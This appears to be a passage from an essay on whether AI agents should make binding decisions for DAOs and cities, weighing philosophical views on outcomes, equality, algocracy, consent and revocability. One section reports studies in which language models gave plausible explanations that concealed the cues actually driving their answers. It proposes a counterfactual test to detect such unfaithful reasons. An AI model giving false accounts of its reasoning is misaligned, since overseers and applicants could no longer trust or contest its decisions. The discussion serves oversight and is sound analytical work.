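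### Better results or an equal say

People can accept an unjust arrangement or reject a fair one, so even a perfect survey would not settle the moral claim. The American philosophers Richard Arneson and Thomas Christiano disagree about what justifies a procedure. To compare their views, suppose an AI agent would judge 90 of a city's next 100 grant applications correctly, and residents would judge 75 correctly by voting.

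Arneson argues that the justified procedure is whichever one leads to the best outcomes in the long run. A vote gives each voter some power over other people's lives, and he thinks nobody has a basic right to such power. On this view the city should let the agent decide, because residents who insist on voting would impose 15 more wrong decisions on each other for the sake of taking part.

But Arneson's test is harder for an AI agent to pass than it appears in the example. All the consequences count, so the agent could make fewer mistakes and still do worse if one mistake emptied the treasury. The city also has to compare the agent with every realistic alternative, including residents who vote with AI advice. If advice raised the residents' score from 75 to 88, the agent's advantage would shrink to two grants. So far nobody has shown that AI agents make better collective decisions than members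 do, since the DAO back-tests measured only whether the agents made the same decisions as members.

Christiano starts from the fact that people disagree about what is good for their community, all make mistakes, and each tend to confuse the common good with their own interests. If some people's judgement rules, the others can reasonably think they are being treated as inferiors. Justice requires that people can see they are being treated as equals, and an equal say in common decisions shows them this. The residents may therefore keep their vote even if the agent would choose better, though they may not use it to take away a minority's basic rights.

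A supporter of AI could answer that the agent treats everyone equally, because no resident has any say over the grants. One reply draws on *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), which quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit and suggests that a democratic state needs collective control "in which individuals equally share", and that handing decisions to AI would not guarantee this. Residents with no control aren't sharing it, and in practice they wouldn't be equal either, because whoever writes the agent's instructions would have more influence than everyone else.

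Christiano thinks citizens should choose society's aims and can leave much of finding the means to experts. A city could follow this division by letting residents vote on the criteria and weights for grants while an agent applies them. This is probably the best compromise between the two views, but aims and means are hard to separate. In the QOC DAO example, a new description of what long-term token holders want reversed the decision, even though the criteria and weights stayed the same.

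The argument from equality is also much stronger for a city than for most DAOs. Residents are supposed to have one vote each, and leaving means moving house. DAO members usually buy their votes, so a member with 42% of the tokens already has far more say than the others. Someone who joined mainly to make money has little reason to object to an agent that increases their returns. A DAO that funds public goods or sets rules for people outside it is more like a city.

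### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, thinks that results and procedure both matter. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms organise decisions and limit what people can do within them. He isn't imagining machines that seize power. People adopt such systems willingly because they are fast and accurate, and gradually lose the ability to follow them. His argument has three steps:

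1. Legitimate decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. The more an organisation relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. That reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of its decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is room, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything unless the algorithm directs them. He fears that people could become similarly dependent on algorithms in public decisions.

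He thinks people need to know more than what a system is for. If software selects them for tax audits, for example, they should be able to examine and question the factors it uses, because an authority that coerces people without allowing this fails to respect them as equals. He accepts that algorithms may bring better results and even less bias, so he does not conclude that people should simply resist them. But he doubts that any remedy would fully preserve both participation and understanding.

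One possible remedy is to give everybody a personal AI assistant to explain the system. Danaher answers with an example from chess played by teams of people and computers. Top human players could handicap their team because they were too inclined to overrule the computer. A DAO member with a good assistant might likewise learn to follow it without understanding the issue any better.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) objects that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so critics need another argument. This may be correct about algorithms, but an organisation that owes applicants a fair hearing still has that duty when it uses an algorithm.

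Another weakness of Danaher's argument is that its first step combines participation with understanding. Members can take part in an ordinary DAO vote, but they can't learn from the tally why a proposal failed. An agent that published its reasons could improve understanding while ending participation. The argument would then count against both arrangements, and the choice between them would depend on which loss is worse.

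### Whether published reasons solve the problem

Supporters can offer rejected applicants scores on each criterion and a written explanation. This helps only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision.

The reasons language models give for their answers often aren't the real ones. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted irrelevant cues in test questions, for example by making "A" the correct answer in every sample question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the cues, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%. Their explanations were plausible but almost never mentioned the cues.

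Models that write out their reasoning before answering have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. These models are old by now, and newer ones may report their reasoning more accurately. But a DAO would need evidence about the model it uses, since an agent that favoured famous applicants could still publish a convincing paragraph about technical feasibility.

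A better check is to change the application and run the agent again. Suppose an agent rejects a request for a mobile wallet and cites the weak revenue plan. Members could submit the original 20 times, then 20 copies with a stronger plan, and 20 under a famous developer's name. If approvals rise from two to 15 with the stronger plan and stay at two with the famous name, the agent probably gave its real reason. If only the famous name raises approvals, the stated reason is false. The test doesn't rely on anything the agent writes about itself, but members need access to the exact model and instructions used for the decision.

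Even an accurate explanation does not by itself justify a decision. The applicant can learn from it what to challenge, but that is useful only if somebody will hear the challenge and can change the result.

### What makes members' consent real

The strongest defence of final decisions by AI is that the members voted to hand over certain decisions, much as they might elect a committee, and anyone who dislikes the outcome can leave or campaign to reverse it. This partly answers Christiano, because members keep a say over who decides. It also fits Arneson's view, because members can dismiss an agent if its results disappoint them.

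How much the vote justifies depends first on who consented and to what. In a token-weighted vote, a few large holders could hand everyone's decisions to an agent. Members who join later can more plausibly be said to have agreed, if the arrangement was clear when they bought their tokens. The terms should also be specific. A vote to let a named model award grants of up to $10,000 for one year, under published criteria, gives the agent much less discretion than a vote for "AI governance".

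#### A working way to take the power back

A DAO may have the right to revoke an agent's power but be unable to use it. Suppose turnout is usually 4.3% of a DAO's tokens, the median in Madhwal and colleagues' data, and revoking the agent's power requires a quorum of 4%. Once the agent takes over, voters have less reason to follow what the DAO does. If turnout drops by a quarter, to 3.2%, the vote misses the quorum and the agent stays in charge even if every remaining voter wants it gone.

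The DAO can avoid this trap by making the agent's power expire every year unless members renew it. Low turnout would then end the arrangement instead of prolonging it. The DAO would have to specify who makes decisions after the power expires, and the agent must have no vote on its own renewal or on the renewal rules. Members also need a quick way to suspend payments while they vote.

#### An affordable exit

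DAO members can usually sell their tokens, but perhaps at a heavy loss. If a treasury holds $20 million and there are 10 million tokens, each token represents $2 of the treasury. If the agent makes a series of bad grants and many holders sell at once, the price might fall to $1.20. A member with 10,000 tokens would then receive $12,000 for a $20,000 share. Even a member who had voted against the agent from the start would lose that $8,000 because of others' choice.

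A fairer arrangement would let members who object exchange their tokens for their share of the treasury before the agent takes over. Moloch DAO, a fund for Ethereum projects, has used such a mechanism, called "ragequit". The exchange would return members' money, but a developer who has spent three years building software for one DAO could not transfer that work elsewhere, and applicants who aren't members would have no tokens to exchange.

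The harder it is to leave, the less a person's decision to stay counts as consent. People accused by Michigan's unemployment system had no way to leave it. A company that objects to how Albania judges public tenders can stop bidding, but it may have to close if the state is its main customer.

#### Members who still understand the issues

An organization can take decisions back from AI agents only if it still has people who can make them. Wuttke and colleagues point out that once AI replaces human expertise, the lost skills and the money already spent make the handover harder to undo. Aave still employed experts when it returned to manual control, but a DAO that had let agents award its grants for five years might have no one left who knew how to judge an application.

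Regular practice would preserve some of that knowledge. If an agent decides 500 applications a year, the DAO could draw 25 at random and have five members judge each one without seeing the agent's answer. That takes 125 readings, compared with 2,500 if five members judged every application. The members would stay familiar with the work, and their disagreements with the agent would give everyone else specific cases to consider before the yearly vote. If the DAO can't find enough people for those 125 readings, it probably couldn't run the grants without the agent, and its members' right to take the power back would have little practical value.
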